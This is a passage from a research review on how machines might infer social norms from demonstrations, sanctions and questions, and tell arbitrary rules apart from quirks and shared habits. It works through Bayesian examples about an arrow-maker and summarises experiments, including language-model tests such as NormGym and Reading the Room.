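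The difference appears when the outcomes change. Where nobody objects, the first man loses nothing by skipping the smoke, while the second still loses 3.94. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if a new environment changes the probabilities of what follows an action, a reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly can imply any value for that action. They note that this result depends on letting the reward vary with the outcome. That assumption seems right for sanctions, since a sanction may or may not follow a breach.

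All these results assume that the machine knows how the person turns a reward into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption, so the machine must infer both the person's reward and their planner. The planner is the process that turns the reward into actions, including all the person's biases and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward is compatible with any behaviour, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour.

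One might hope to exclude such planners by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. For any reasonable programming language, they show that three strange explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. Applied to the arrow-maker, they are:

- He wants nothing, and smokes feathers regardless.
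- He wants to do exactly what he does at each moment, and never looks further ahead.
- He wants the opposite of everything he does, and always chooses what he wants least.

Reversing both the planner and the reward in a sensible explanation also gives one that is about as simple. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the three above, because it has to describe every human bias in detail. For arbitrary details, the first explanation on the list could even be right, since a man who smokes his feathers purely from habit may want nothing from it.

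### Quirk, shared habit or norm

The theorems concern one person's reward, whereas a norm belongs to a group, so a machine that watches several people can rule out some explanations but not all. An odd detail might be one man's quirk, a habit the village shares but does not enforce, or a norm. The probabilities that follow for these three hypotheses are made up for illustration.

Suppose first that the machine watches one man, who smokes his feathers 98% of the time whatever his reason. If he smokes the feathers for all *n* arrows, the probability of that record is 0.98ⁿ under each of the three hypotheses. The ratio between any two of these probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, therefore stays at 1 however many arrows the machine sees. It would move away from 1 only if people followed norms more consistently than their own habits. There is no obvious reason to expect that of this man,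 since he also keeps a habit of his own consistently, humming whenever he works.

A smoked feather is some evidence of a norm if the machine was already checking for this habit before it saw the man, since most men would smoke their feathers under a norm and few would happen to have this particular quirk. But if the machine noticed the smoking only because he did it, it is little evidence of a norm, because nearly everyone has some odd habit.

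More people help a great deal. Suppose that 95% of men show the detail under a norm, while under the quirk hypothesis each man has it independently with a probability of 20%. If the machine had settled on the detail in advance and then sees it in three men out of three, the probabilities are

- 0.95³ ≈ 0.86 under a norm,
- 0.2³ = 0.008 under independent quirks.

The ratio is about 107 to 1. If the first man's behaviour drew the machine's attention to the detail, only the other two men count as evidence, and the ratio falls to (0.95 / 0.2)² ≈ 23 to 1. Coincidence is an unlikely explanation in either case.

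But a shared habit also leads 95% of men to smoke their feathers, so the probability that all three men do so is 0.86, the same as under the norm. The table starts from equal probabilities for the three hypotheses and updates them by Bayes's rule.

| What the machine has seen | Quirk | Shared habit | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| One man, ten thousand smoked arrows | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
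| Three men, detail noticed in the first | 2.2% | 48.9% | 48.9% |
| Three men, detail chosen in advance | 0.5% | 49.8% | 49.8% |
| Thirty men, all with smoked arrows | 0.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The calculation assumes that if the behavior is a quirk, each man acquired it independently, which may overstate the evidence for a rule. Three brothers who learned from the same father could share a habit that nobody else in the village has. A machine that watched only that family would mistake the family's habit for a village-wide convention.

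Methods for learning from several people have the same limit. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) assumes that each demonstrator's reward comes from a common distribution, which the machine estimates along with the individual rewards. After watching three men, such a machine could work out that they all smoke their feathers and only one hums. It would then expect the next man to smoke his feathers too, and it could avoid copying the humming. But the common distribution describes only which rewards are frequent in a group, not why. The machine would make the same estimate for men who all smoke their feathers because they enjoy the result as for men who all do it because they fear each other's mockery.

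### Two opposite mistakes

A machine that can't tell these explanations apart may treat a rule as waste. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues foresee this error in an arrow-making machine that keeps only the useful steps. The machine may ignore whatever does not affect an arrow's flight because its designers told it that it is learning to make arrows. Or its model may have no feature for the detail, so the machine attributes the detail to clumsiness, as in the example with β = 0. In both cases, a more capable machine makes the mistake more thoroughly because it is better at finding steps to leave out.

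The opposite mistake is to keep the detail but treat it as the person's own preference. A household assistant that orders clothes for its owner may have seen him wear black to several funerals. If it concludes that he likes black, it may order him a black suit for a summer wedding. If it takes the occasion into account, it may conclude that he likes black at funerals, and then order black for a funeral in a country where mourners wear white.

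A machine that mistakes a rule for a personal preference also follows it too seldom. Suppose the assistant starts working for the man's sister. It has learned that he likes black at funerals but knows nothing about her tastes, so it may choose yellow clothes for her to wear to the next one. A person keeps a preference wherever they go, whereas a norm applies to everyone in a community for as long as they are there. The machine therefore follows the rule for its owner even in places where it doesn't apply, and ignores it for other people in places where it does.

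Either mistake can be the worse one. In the earlier example, smoking the feathers took 1 unit of effort and spared the machine an expected sanction of 2. Ignoring a real rule therefore loses it a net 1 unit per arrow, and following a rule that doesn't exist also loses it 1. If sanctions are the only reason to comply, and *p* is the probability that the detail is a norm, smoking is worthwhile when 2*p* is greater than 1. After watching three men, the machine puts *p* at 49.8%, so smoking and not smoking are almost equally good, and watching thirty men would not change that.

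### Situations in which the explanations differ

Sometimes the ambiguity does no harm. Skalse and colleagues point out that a machine need not know the true reward if every reward that fits the demonstrations would lead it to do the same thing. For example, a machine that makes arrows in the same village, for the same men, can copy what they do without knowing why they do it.

Rawat and Rust describe what they believe is the largest published use of inverse reinforcement learning. It inferred Google Maps users' preferences from 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24%. Suppose drivers avoid a certain street, either because they find it ugly or because the residents glare at anyone who drives through. The app should recommend another route in either case, and that recommendation would be wrong only if the residents stopped glaring.

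For the arrow-maker, the three hypotheses make different predictions only in some situations.

| Situation | Quirk | Shared habit | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| He makes another arrow in his village | He smokes it | He smokes it | He smokes it |
| His neighbours make arrows | Few smoke them | Most smoke them | Most smoke them |
| He works where nobody will ever know | He smokes it | He smokes it | He may stop |
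| He moves to a village that does not smoke feathers | He smokes it | He may stop if he was following others | He may stop |
| Someone else leaves feathers unsmoked | Nobody minds | Nobody minds | People object |

Ten thousand more arrows would add evidence only to the first row, where all the predictions agree. Filming him from more angles, or with a different kind of bamboo, would not help either, because such changes affect the task but not his relations with the village. The theorems already assume a perfect record of behaviour, so more data of the same kind would not change their conclusions.

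Checking whether a man keeps to a practice when unobserved is a natural test but a weak one, since many people follow rules that nobody enforces, as most participants did in the red-light experiments. Suppose that in private 60% of men would smoke their feathers if smoking them is a norm, and 95% would if it is a shared habit. A man who leaves them unsmoked then favours the norm by 0.40 / 0.05, or 8 to 1, but a man who smokes them favours the habit by only 0.95 / 0.60, or about 1.6 to 1. The test is also hard to run, because a man who knows that a machine is filming him is not unobserved.

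Moving to another community is a good test for a quirk, because the man takes it with him. It is less good at separating norms from habits that people keep only because others do. The woman in high heels would also change her shoes among friends who wore flat ones, while some emigrants keep the rules of their old home out of loyalty or respect. The last row separates a norm from a shared habit most directly, because only norms are enforced. But the machine must then watch how people respond to a breach, which a film of a man making an arrow does not show.

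Cao and colleagues prove that observing behaviour in two sufficiently different environments determines the reward completely, apart from a constant that has no effect on choices. The proof requires the reward to be the same in both environments, and with arbitrary rules it often isn't. If smoking is worth 3.94 to a man in his own village and nothing in the next one, no single reward for smoking fits his behaviour in both. With limited data, a machine might not detect the conflict and settle on a value in between, which would be wrong in both places. It could avoid this by counting the village and the onlookers as part of the situation, so that each combination has its own reward, but its designers would first have to suspect that these things matter.

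Armstrong and Mindermann are more pessimistic about additional environments, because a machine that does not know how a person plans can always explain a change in behaviour by some new irrationality. The two results are compatible, since Cao and colleagues assume that they know how the person chooses. In practice our knowledge is somewhere in between, because psychologists know a good deal about human choice but have no complete theory of it.

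A better model of human psychology would help a machine estimate the size of *w* more than it would help it identify its source. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list some ways the usual models are wrong about people. Most assume, for instance, that people discount the future at a constant rate, whereas people tend to give extra weight to immediate outcomes. A machine that modelled this could estimate more accurately how large a future sanction would have to be to produce the behaviour it saw, but it still could not tell whether there was any such sanction. Better planning would help even less, since it would only make the machine better at pursuing whatever reward it had inferred.

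### Prior knowledge about human societies

No sensible observer starts with equal probabilities for the three hypotheses. Someone who knows that societies have rules about mourning does not seriously consider that thirty mourners in black all just like the color. A machine could start with the same knowledge, and a language model that has read about thousands of funerals presumably does. This objection shows that the theorems do not make the problem hopeless in practice.

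Armstrong and Mindermann note that people constantly judge one another's wishes and mistakes, and often agree, although the theorem applies to people too. They infer that people must share "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. An agent with suitable normative assumptions could settle many cases that behaviour alone leaves open.

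By Bayes's rule, the odds between two hypotheses after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Between a norm and a shared habit the ratio is 1, so the odds do not change. Two machines can therefore watch the same men, fit the record equally well and still act differently. If a machine starts at 20 to 1 in favour of a norm, *p* is about 95% once it has ruled out a quirk. The expected sanction is then 1.9, and it should smoke the feathers. If it starts at 20 to 1 in favour of a habit, *p* is about 5% and it should not smoke them.

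Therefore, no number of demonstrations will correct a mistaken prior. Economists run the same risk when they infer preferences from choices. Rawat and Rust explain that one standard method is to assume the reward for one action in each situation and calculate the others from it. If the assumption is wrong, the model still reproduces the observed behaviour perfectly, and its errors appear only when it is used to predict what people will do after a change.

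General knowledge is also least reliable for silly rules. An agent can safely guess that any village has some rule against theft and some rules about dress or craft, but not whether the craft rules concern smoke, feathers or the length of an arrow. The prior may also depend on whose judgment the designers build in. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 comparison in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour.

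A language model can guess that mourners in black are following a norm partly because it has learned from written advice on what to wear to funerals and complaints about guests who wore something else. Those texts record people stating and enforcing the rule, so a model that relies on them has learned from more than demonstrations. It will know least about communities whose disputes over such rules nobody has written down.

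## Inferring rules from many people and from sanctions

A machine that has watched thirty men smoke their feathers still can't predict what would happen to a man who stopped. Comparing people who do the same task in different ways can expose personal quirks, and following people through different tasks can separate a rule from the goal of a task. But to separate a norm from a shared habit, the machine has to see how others react when someone breaks the pattern.

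### Different people, one task

Experts often pursue the same goal in different styles. Tennis players all want to win, for instance, but some rush to the net and others wait for their opponent to make a mistake. Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, use such differences to find out what the goal is. Their method takes demonstrations of one task, each with a label for its style, and assumes that a person with style *i* pursues the reward

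Rᵢ = R₀ + αᵢSᵢ.

Here R₀ is the same for everyone, Sᵢ belongs to one style, and αᵢ sets how much that style matters. For each style, training repeats three steps:

1. An imitating program attempts the task in that style.
2. The training program compares these attempts with the real demonstrations and adjusts R₀ and Sᵢ so that the demonstrations score higher. It applies a penalty for large values of Sᵢ, so whatever helps to explain every style tends to end up in R₀.
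3. The imitating program practises until it earns more of the adjusted reward.

Chen and colleagues tried this on a simulated cart that balances a pole, with 20 styles such as letting the pole lean to the left or right. The learned R₀ was highest when the pole was upright, and its correlation with the true task reward was 0.998. A standard method that fits one reward to everyone reached only 0.51, because the reward it learned included parts of some styles. For a simulated hopping robot with two styles, the correlation was 0.943 with their method and 0.89 with the standard one. The styles were harder to recover, with an average correlation of 0.78 for the pole. Ten people also guided a robot arm through three table tennis strokes, and after half an hour of training on each stroke, the robot hit 83% of the balls.

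Suppose ten men make arrows. All ten smoke the feathers, and one also hums. A reward for humming explains only one man's behaviour, so it becomes part of his style. A reward for smoking could be added to each of the ten styles, but the training program would then penalise it ten times. The program doesn't penalise the task reward R₀, so smoking becomes part of the task. An eleventh man who left his feathers unsmoked would change little, because one style that opposes smoking is penalised less than ten that favour it.

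The machine would leave out the humming but still smoke the feathers for a customer in a distant city, because its reward now includes smoked feathers as part of a good arrow. The method also needs someone to label the styles, although Chen and colleagues suggest that other methods could infer the labels.

### The same restriction in different tasks

Whether we ask a friend to make toast or wash the dishes, we expect them not to break our plates. *Inverse constraint learning* is a way to find restrictions like this, which stay the same when the goal changes. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) introduced the problem of learning one restriction from several tasks. Its example is a car that must avoid the scene of an accident wherever it is going.

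Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, give a learning program the reward for each task along with an expert's demonstrations. The program can therefore work out what someone without restrictions would do, and it looks for rewarding actions that the expert passed up. It repeats two steps:

1. For each task *k*, it trains a policy π_k that earns as much reward as possible within its current guess at the restriction.
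2. It replaces the guess with the restriction *c* that its own policies break most and the experts break least. This is the *c* that maximises Σ [J(π_k, c) − J(π_k^E, c)], where the sum runs over the tasks, J measures how much a policy breaks *c*, and π_k^E is the expert's policy.

One task is usually not enough to infer what is forbidden. An expert who walks from one door to another leaves most of the room unvisited, and the program may infer that the rest is off limits. Kim and colleagues showed this with ten tasks in a simulated maze, where a four-legged robot could walk through the walls but was penalized for each step inside one. From a single task, the program inferred extra walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Learning a restriction from each task separately and then combining all ten also failed. When the program learned from all ten tasks together, it approximately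 recovered the walls.

Recovering a restriction exactly would take far more varied demonstrations. The proof requires as many distinct demonstrations as there are pairs of situations and actions, and each must reach the limit the restriction sets. A workshop with 20 situations and 5 actions would need 100. Kim and colleagues consider this too demanding and prove a weaker result, that a program that has seen enough tasks drawn at random from some range will behave safely on average in new tasks from the same range. Halving the error takes about four times as many tasks.

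An arrow-making machine could distinguish a restriction from the goal of any one task by comparing what a person does across tasks. But a man who avoids bright colours in everything he makes may just dislike them. The machine could rule out that explanation by also comparing people, though a restriction that everyone observes in every task could still be a shared habit.

Many arbitrary rules also apply to only one activity. The Awá keep bright feathers off their arrows but use them in ritual headbands, so a program that looked for one restriction across both tasks would find none on bright feathers. Its designers could let the restriction differ between arrows and headbands, but then the program could learn nothing about arrows from the headbands.

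Even a correctly learned restriction may not suit an agent with a different body. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove that the method recovers the forbidden region plus every state from which the demonstrator could no longer avoid it. A program that watches a car drive through a forest would learn the positions and speeds at which that car can no longer avoid the trees, rather than where the trees are. An expert never enters the forbidden region or the larger one, so safe demonstrations can't distinguish them.

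Suppose nobody may cross a line on a temple floor, and visitors at walking speed can stop within half a metre. The machine learns that it must not move at that speed within half a metre of the line. A heavy robot that needs two metres to stop could obey this restriction and still roll across the line. To avoid crossing it, the robot would have to work out where the line is from what it knows about how people walk.

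Other conventions concern the order of actions, such as taking off one's shoes before going in. *ILCL* (2025) presents a method that learns such restrictions from demonstrations and expresses them as logical formulas. In new environments, agents using the learned formulas had an average violation rate of 7.8%, about as low as with the true formulas, although the learned formulas were often written differently from the true ones. However, the formulas describe what the demonstrators did, not whether anyone would have objected if they had acted differently.

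### Rules as explicit hypotheses

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, start with a list of possible rules and work out which of them best explain why others act against their own interests. Each agent assumes that the others pursue their own rewards but follow shared rules. After seeing an action *a* in situation *s*, it updates its belief in each rule *ν* separately:

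P_new(ν) ∝ P(a | s, ν) × P_old(ν), where P(a | s, ν) ∝ exp(Q^ν(s, a)).

The second expression is the choice formula from inverse reinforcement learning with β = 1, except that Q^ν includes a penalty for breaking *ν*, which makes actions that break the rule less likely.

Suppose an agent walks past an apple on a neighbour's land. If eating it is worth 2 more than walking on, an agent with no rule would walk on about 12% of the time. If a rule against taking the apple subtracts 3 from the value of eating it, the agent would walk on 73% of the time. The likelihood ratio is about 6, so an observer who initially gave the rule a 5% chance would give it 24% after seeing this once and 99% after seeing it four times. If eating the apple were instead worth 3 less than walking on, agents would walk on 95% of the time even without a rule. The ratio would then be only 1.05, and walking past would be almost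 no evidence of a rule. By this reasoning, a silly rule is easiest to detect when following it takes effort and brings no visible reward.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested the method in a simulated orchard where apples stopped growing well if nobody cleaned the river. A learner with 68 candidate rules watched three experienced agents who followed five of them. Within 300 steps it had learned most of the five, whereas methods that learn norms by trial and error from punishment need millions of steps. At the end it had found 83% of the real rules, but only 32% of the rules it inferred were real, which corresponds to roughly four real rules and nine that did not exist.

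Some of the imaginary rules came from coincidence. For example, regular cleaning kept the river from ever getting more than 55% dirty, so the learner concluded that nobody was allowed to move when it was dirtier than that. Other imaginary rules overlapped with real ones, and because the program updated each belief separately, accepting one rule did not make a similar one less plausible. The learner also missed a real rule that farmers had to pay the cleaners. Farmers had to run after the cleaners to pay them and often failed, so the learner's average confidence in that rule ended at only 0.4.

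Rare duties were also hard to pass on. When new agents gradually replaced old ones, a prohibition survived even if each agent lived for only 50 steps, but the agents forgot their duties even when they lived for 600. The duties belonged to particular roles, which only two agents held at a time, so learners saw few examples. The agents also reconsidered which rules to follow every ten steps, so they often abandoned duties halfway.

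None of these experiments included sanctions. The designers instead made the agents averse to breaking any rule they believed in. The agents have no separate hypothesis for a pattern that everyone follows and nobody enforces, so if all the women in a fashionable circle wore uncomfortable heels, an agent might conclude that they were obliged to.

Agents of this kind can also create rules. Three learners that started with no rules came to share some, many of them silly, by watching each other and trying out rules that might exist. Several such machines in one household could turn a coincidence into a rule that no person wanted. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan note that sanctions could be added to their framework, both as evidence that a rule exists and as a reason to obey it.

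### Reactions to a breach

One research question in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) is how an agent could detect a prohibition that it never sees anyone enforce. The problem is much easier when the agent sees people enforce the rule.

Suppose disapproval follows 60% of breaches if smoking the feathers is a norm, and 5% if it is only a shared habit, because a few people will object for reasons of their own. If a man leaves his feathers unsmoked and a neighbour scolds him, the likelihood ratio in favour of a norm is 0.6 / 0.05 = 12. The table starts from equal probabilities for a norm and a shared habit.

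| What the machine sees | Likelihood ratio, norm to habit | Probability of a norm |
|---|---|---|
| Thirty more men smoke their feathers | 1 | 50% |
| One breach, with disapproval | 12 | 92% |
| One breach, no reaction | 0.42 | 30% |
| Two breaches, disapproval of one | 5.1 | 83% |
| Two breaches, no reaction to either | 0.18 | 15% |
| Two breaches, disapproval of both | 144 | 99% |

One scolding is therefore better evidence of a rule than any number of smoked arrows, but the machine has to see it happen. If 95% of men follow the practice, the machine needs 20 observations on average to see one deviation. There is a 36% chance that 20 observations will include none, and it needs 59 to be 95% sure of seeing at least one. If people kept the rule 99.9% of the time, it would need 1,000 observations on average. Well-kept rules leave little evidence of their enforcement, so the rules people take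 most seriously may be the hardest for an agent to detect.

Conversation makes up for some of this shortage. If villagers still laugh about the man with the long arrows, a machine can learn from his breach without having seen it. Leibo and colleagues add that people often direct sanctions at a role, such as pedestrian or senator, rather than at a particular person. A remark that no proper hunter carries a cold arrow is evidence of a rule even if nobody has broken it for years.

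*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) describes agents that learn from a public record of sanctions. Whenever one agent is close enough to punish another, the record stores what the first agent saw and whether it punished. Each agent trains a neural-network classifier on this record to estimate how likely the group is to punish what the agent now sees. The agent earns a bonus for punishing if the estimate is at least 50% and loses twice that amount for punishing if the estimate is lower. It gets no direct reward for obeying but learns to obey because a punished agent freezes for 25 steps, and a second punishment soon afterwards takes away 10 points.

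In one of the two test games, the agents plant berries of three colours. A colour grows faster the more of it there is, so the group does best if everyone plants the same one. But half of the agents prefer red and half prefer green. Groups with the classifier came closer to planting a single colour than groups without it, and earned more in total. Some of them settled on blue, which no agent preferred, because the classifier had reinforced whatever the group happened to approve of early on. The classifier also raised total reward in the other game, where groups had to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up. The gain was smaller when agents learned only from sanctions they had observed themselves.

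Vinitsky and colleagues may have run into the shortage of evidence. When the classifier kept learning throughout the pollution game, total reward rose quickly and then fell. One possible explanation is that once agents stopped misbehaving, the classifier had no new examples of misbehaviour and lost the ability to recognise it. Another is that agents still punished cooperative behaviour by accident, and the classifier learned to recommend this. The researchers could not tell which explanation was right, and they avoided the problem by freezing the classifier after a fixed period. A machine with a frozen classifier would not detect later changes to the village's rules.

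### What a sanction is about

The agents in these games also hit each other to get at food, and the classifier counted those hits as sanctions. People likewise react to each other for reasons other than enforcing rules, so a machine has to consider who objects, to what, and why.

An objection from someone with nothing at stake is better evidence of a norm than a complaint from someone who has lost something. Chen, Zeng and Ma (2020), in *The source of punishment matters*, had people observe a game in which either the victim or a third party punished an unfair division of money. In both experiments, punishment by a third party did more than punishment by the victim to convince observers that unfair division was unusual and unacceptable. Objections to breaking a silly rule are all of this stronger kind, since breaking one harms nobody and every objector is a third party.

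A neighbour may still have a private dislike of unsmoked feathers. Suppose the 5% in the calculation stands for such neighbours, who object to every breach. If two different neighbours object to two breaches, the ratio is 144. If the same neighbour objects both times, it is only 0.36 / 0.05 = 7.2. That is lower than the 12 after his first objection, because under a norm he would probably have let at least one of the breaches pass. The machine should therefore track how many different people object as well as the number of objections.

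Observers also judge the person who punishes. *What people learn from punishment* (Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2025) reports online experiments in which punishment sometimes taught observers a norm and sometimes undermined the authority's legitimacy. The paper's model shows that people can rationally interpret the same punishment in opposite ways. A machine that had reason to think a village elder was acting on a private grudge should learn little about the village's rules from his scolding.

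As *Reading the Room* points out, sanctions often do not reveal which rule someone broke. The Awá man's arrows were both unusually long and brightly coloured, so the mockery could have been about the length, the colour or both. To find out which, a machine would have to see how the villagers reacted to a long arrow with dark feathers or a short one with bright feathers.

The figure of 60% also depends on how a community usually enforces its rules. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* (Désilets, Brisson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can learn this by watching others. The 314 participants, all from Quebec, read 17 short scenes in which someone broke a norm, for example by swearing at their children's daycare. For each scene, they chose whether to do nothing, gossip about the person, avoid the person or make a derogatory remark.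 They then guessed how other people had reacted to 22 new scenes and saw those people's real answers. The researchers had selected these answers so that 15 of the 22 showed the same punishment. Finally, the participants judged the original 17 scenes again.

Participants became more likely to choose the punishment they had seen, even though they had seen it used in other scenes. A typical participant's estimated probability of gossiping about an average scene rose from 2.6% to 6.0% after seeing mostly gossip. The increases were smaller for avoidance (from 1.2% to 2.7%) and remarks (from 1.0% to 1.6%), and each was significantly larger than the change in only one of the two comparison groups. Participants had learned something general about how a group punishes but not what it forbids, since their ratings of how inappropriate the acts were did not change overall. Most participants were well-educated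 white women. No group watched people who mostly did nothing, so the study does not show whether people learn leniency in the same way.

Knowledge of this kind would help a machine interpret silence. Across all participants and scenes, people initially chose to do nothing 73% of the time and to make a remark only 10% of the time. A machine nearby would hear the remark but miss the gossip, which happens later. If visible disapproval followed 10% of breaches of a norm and 5% of breaches of a habit, one scolding would give a likelihood ratio of only 2 in favor of a norm. A breach without a reaction would give a ratio of 0.95, which is almost no evidence. The machine would learn more by listening to gossip than by waiting for a rebuke. The true rate of visible disapproval may be higher, though, since participants could not choose milder reactions such as a polite request.

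### Asking people and trying a deviation

A machine can ask whether a practice is a norm or a habit instead of waiting for a breach. Suppose again that smoking an arrow's feathers takes 1 unit of effort and that each objection is as bad for the machine as losing 5 units. If disapproval follows 60% of breaches under a norm and 5% under a habit, leaving an arrow unsmoked leads to an average loss of 3 under a norm and 0.25 under a habit. If the two are equally likely, the machine does best to smoke every arrow and lose 1 each time. A correct answer would let it smoke arrows only under a norm, which would reduce its average loss to 0.625.

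Villagers sometimes answer wrongly. If they call smoking a rule 90% of the time when it is one and 20% of the time when it is not, a machine that follows one villager's answer has an average loss of 0.8 per arrow. Asking a question that takes time and goodwill worth 5 units then breaks even after 25 arrows.

A villager would answer "Do you smoke your feathers?" the same way whether smoking them was a norm or a habit, so it is more useful to ask "Would anyone mind if I didn't?" An answer can also reveal a rule's scope, such as that bright feathers are wrong on arrows but right on headbands, which might otherwise take many observations to discover.

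People can often state a rule precisely, as the women in Bas-Zaire did when they named a minimum soaking time for cassava. But many would struggle to say how close one may stand to a stranger. A polite host might also tell a guest not to worry about a rule that the neighbours take seriously. Some questions are also offensive to ask.

Alternatively, the machine can leave one arrow unsmoked and see whether anyone reacts. This loses an average of 2 units compared with smoking the arrow if the practice is a norm, and saves 0.75 if it is a habit. An objection makes a norm very likely. If nobody reacts, the probability of a norm is still 30%, and leaving the next arrow unsmoked would lose 1.07 units on average, slightly more than smoking it would. A second trial without a reaction would lower the probability to 15%, and the machine could then stop smoking its arrows.

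These numbers depend on villagers treating the machine as they treat each other. People often make allowances for newcomers, so silence after the machine's breach is weaker evidence than silence after a villager's. An objection is also weak evidence if the villagers dislike the machine and would have objected to a smoked arrow too.

Some deviations are too dangerous to try. Permanent exclusion, a loss of 20 in the earlier example, outweighs the effort of smoking nineteen arrows. Breaking an important rule harms other people, so the machine should experiment only where it has good reason to think a breach is harmless. It should not, for example, leave out the last step in preparing manioc to find out whether anyone enforces it. Even a harmless breach may encourage others to break the rule, as single rule-breakers did in the red-light experiments. It is safer to signal a deviation before making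 it. The machine could pick up a bright feather in front of the villagers, pause before tying it on, and put it back if anyone frowns.

Current language models seem to rely too heavily on their own mistakes to infer rules. In NormGym, the simulated community with a hidden rule, Li and colleagues recorded each model's stated belief about the rule as it moved among the residents. These beliefs improved most after the model itself was sanctioned, less after it saw a resident sanctioned, and hardly at all after it saw residents comply. Most human participants said they relied on watching others, and some of them said they also relied on their own mistakes.

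One model, GPT-5.6 Sol, came to believe that agents had to stay more than six squares away from members of other groups. It saw other agents make 173 moves that broke this supposed rule without any sanction, but gave up the belief only after one of its own moves was sanctioned. In NormGym every breach draws an immediate, visible sanction, so a single unsanctioned move of this kind should have been enough to disprove the rule. Li and colleagues had also made sure that at least one resident broke the real rule during each learning period, so the models did not face the usual shortage of evidence.

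### Taking rules to a new community

Once a machine has learned a rule, it may have to apply it somewhere else. In NormGym, the strongest model, Claude Opus 5, finished its errands without breaking the rule in 55.3% of tests in the layout where it had learned the rule, and in 51.3% in unfamiliar layouts. It kept a written statement of the rule it had inferred. The better of two kinds of reinforcement-learning agent, which had no such statement, fell from 12.7% to 2.0%. Because the rule stayed the same, these tests show how well agents apply a rule in a new place, but not what they should expect from a new community.

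Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe that important rules tend to vary between communities only for a reason, but silly rules can vary arbitrarily. A machine can use this to predict which rules it will meet in a new community. If it expected all rules to vary equally, it would be too confident of meeting a familiar dress code again and not confident enough of meeting a rule against speeding. It should expect to find an important rule again unless the reason for the rule is absent, as with a rule about soaking manioc, which is useful only where the roots are poisonous.

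Suppose an important rule holds in nine communities out of ten and a silly rule in one out of ten. If the machine sees one breach that meets with disapproval, the likelihood ratio of 12 raises the probability that the rule holds from 90% to 99% for the important rule and from 10% to 57% for the silly one. Three breaches without a reaction would lower the important rule's probability from 90% to 40%, so a few observations can overturn even a strong expectation. The machine should be slower to act on a lack of reaction if the rule prevents serious harm, since people may have failed to react for other reasons.

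Enforcement also varies between communities. Désilets and colleagues cite a survey of 57 countries. In 26 of them, people considered verbal confrontation the most appropriate response to someone breaking a rule, while people in Canada and the United States generally preferred to do nothing. A machine that moved from one of those 26 countries to Canada might mistake people's silence for permission.

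The machine also has to notice when it has entered a new community, which may be a single household in a village it knows well. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* lists detecting such sub-communities among its research questions.

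## Tests of language models among rules and quirks

A language model that orders a black suit for a funeral may only be repeating what it has read, so this choice does not show that it can learn a rule by watching people. Tests that use familiar norms, such as NormAct, have the same problem. *Reading the Room*, which Andrea Wynn, Gillian Hadfield and colleagues released in October 2026, avoids it by inventing rules for a small community of language models. Another model then joins the community without knowing its rules.

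### A debate with a hidden rule

The newcomer is Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google. It joins two established agents, both running OpenAI's small GPT-5 Nano, to debate questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice problems. Each agent writes an answer and then revises it over three rounds after reading the others' replies. The established agents know the community's rule. They share their reasoning with the newcomer if its latest reply obeys the rule, and otherwise send only "No response." A newcomer that learns the rule therefore sees arguments that could improve its answers.

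The 48 rules are arbitrary, and a program can check each of them. Thirty-eight concern ordinary text. For example, a reply may have to include a smiley, stay under 30 words, contain exactly three paragraphs or use the word "true" exactly twice. The other ten require made-up words, such as "gramblix" at the start of every reply or "drendal" instead of "and".

The community debates 50 questions under each rule. At first the newcomer mostly watches the established agents talk, then takes part more often as the debates go on. In the baseline condition, the newcomer had only a memory of up to ten past debates to help it. It failed to learn the rules, and its accuracy stayed below 0.3.

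The baseline is a hard test because the newcomer's instructions never mention a rule. They require it to find "constructive ways to re-establish dialogue" if other agents are unwilling to engage. A newcomer that receives "No response." might reasonably try to be friendlier, and a person in the same position might also take a while to suspect that the others were waiting for a musical note.

### Four norm modules

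Wynn and colleagues then added a norm module, a program that uses a second language model to rewrite the newcomer's reply before the others see it. They compared four designs:

- Direct edit shows the model several past conversations and tells it to make the reply consistent with their communication patterns.
- Infer then edit has the model summarise the community's criterion in one or two sentences, then edit the reply to satisfy that summary.
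- The contrastive module compares conversations among the established agents with conversations in which the newcomer broke the rule. The model looks for the simplest rule that explains the difference, and checks its guess against later conversations.
- The theory of mind module has the model state its own best guess, infer what each established agent believes the rule to be, and combine these guesses into one instruction for editing.

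Each module ran on Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3 8B or GPT-5 Nano. The table gives the average share of replies that followed each of several overlapping kinds of rule.

| Kind of rule | Following rate |
|---|---|
| A local edit, such as adding a symbol or a fixed phrase | 0.61 |
| Using a word at least a certain number of times | 0.42 |
| Controlling the whole reply | 0.32 |
| Replacing an ordinary word with a made-up one | 0.30 |
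| Using a word an exact number of times | 0.17 |

The average was 0.69 with Gemma 4 31B, 0.36 with Qwen3 8B and 0.35 with GPT-5 Nano. But even Gemma 4 31B reached only 0.28 on exact counts. Many of these failures may be counting errors, since a model that has learned that "true" must appear exactly twice can still miscount. The rates also understate how well the newcomer did once it had seen enough, because they average over all rounds, including those in which it was only observing.

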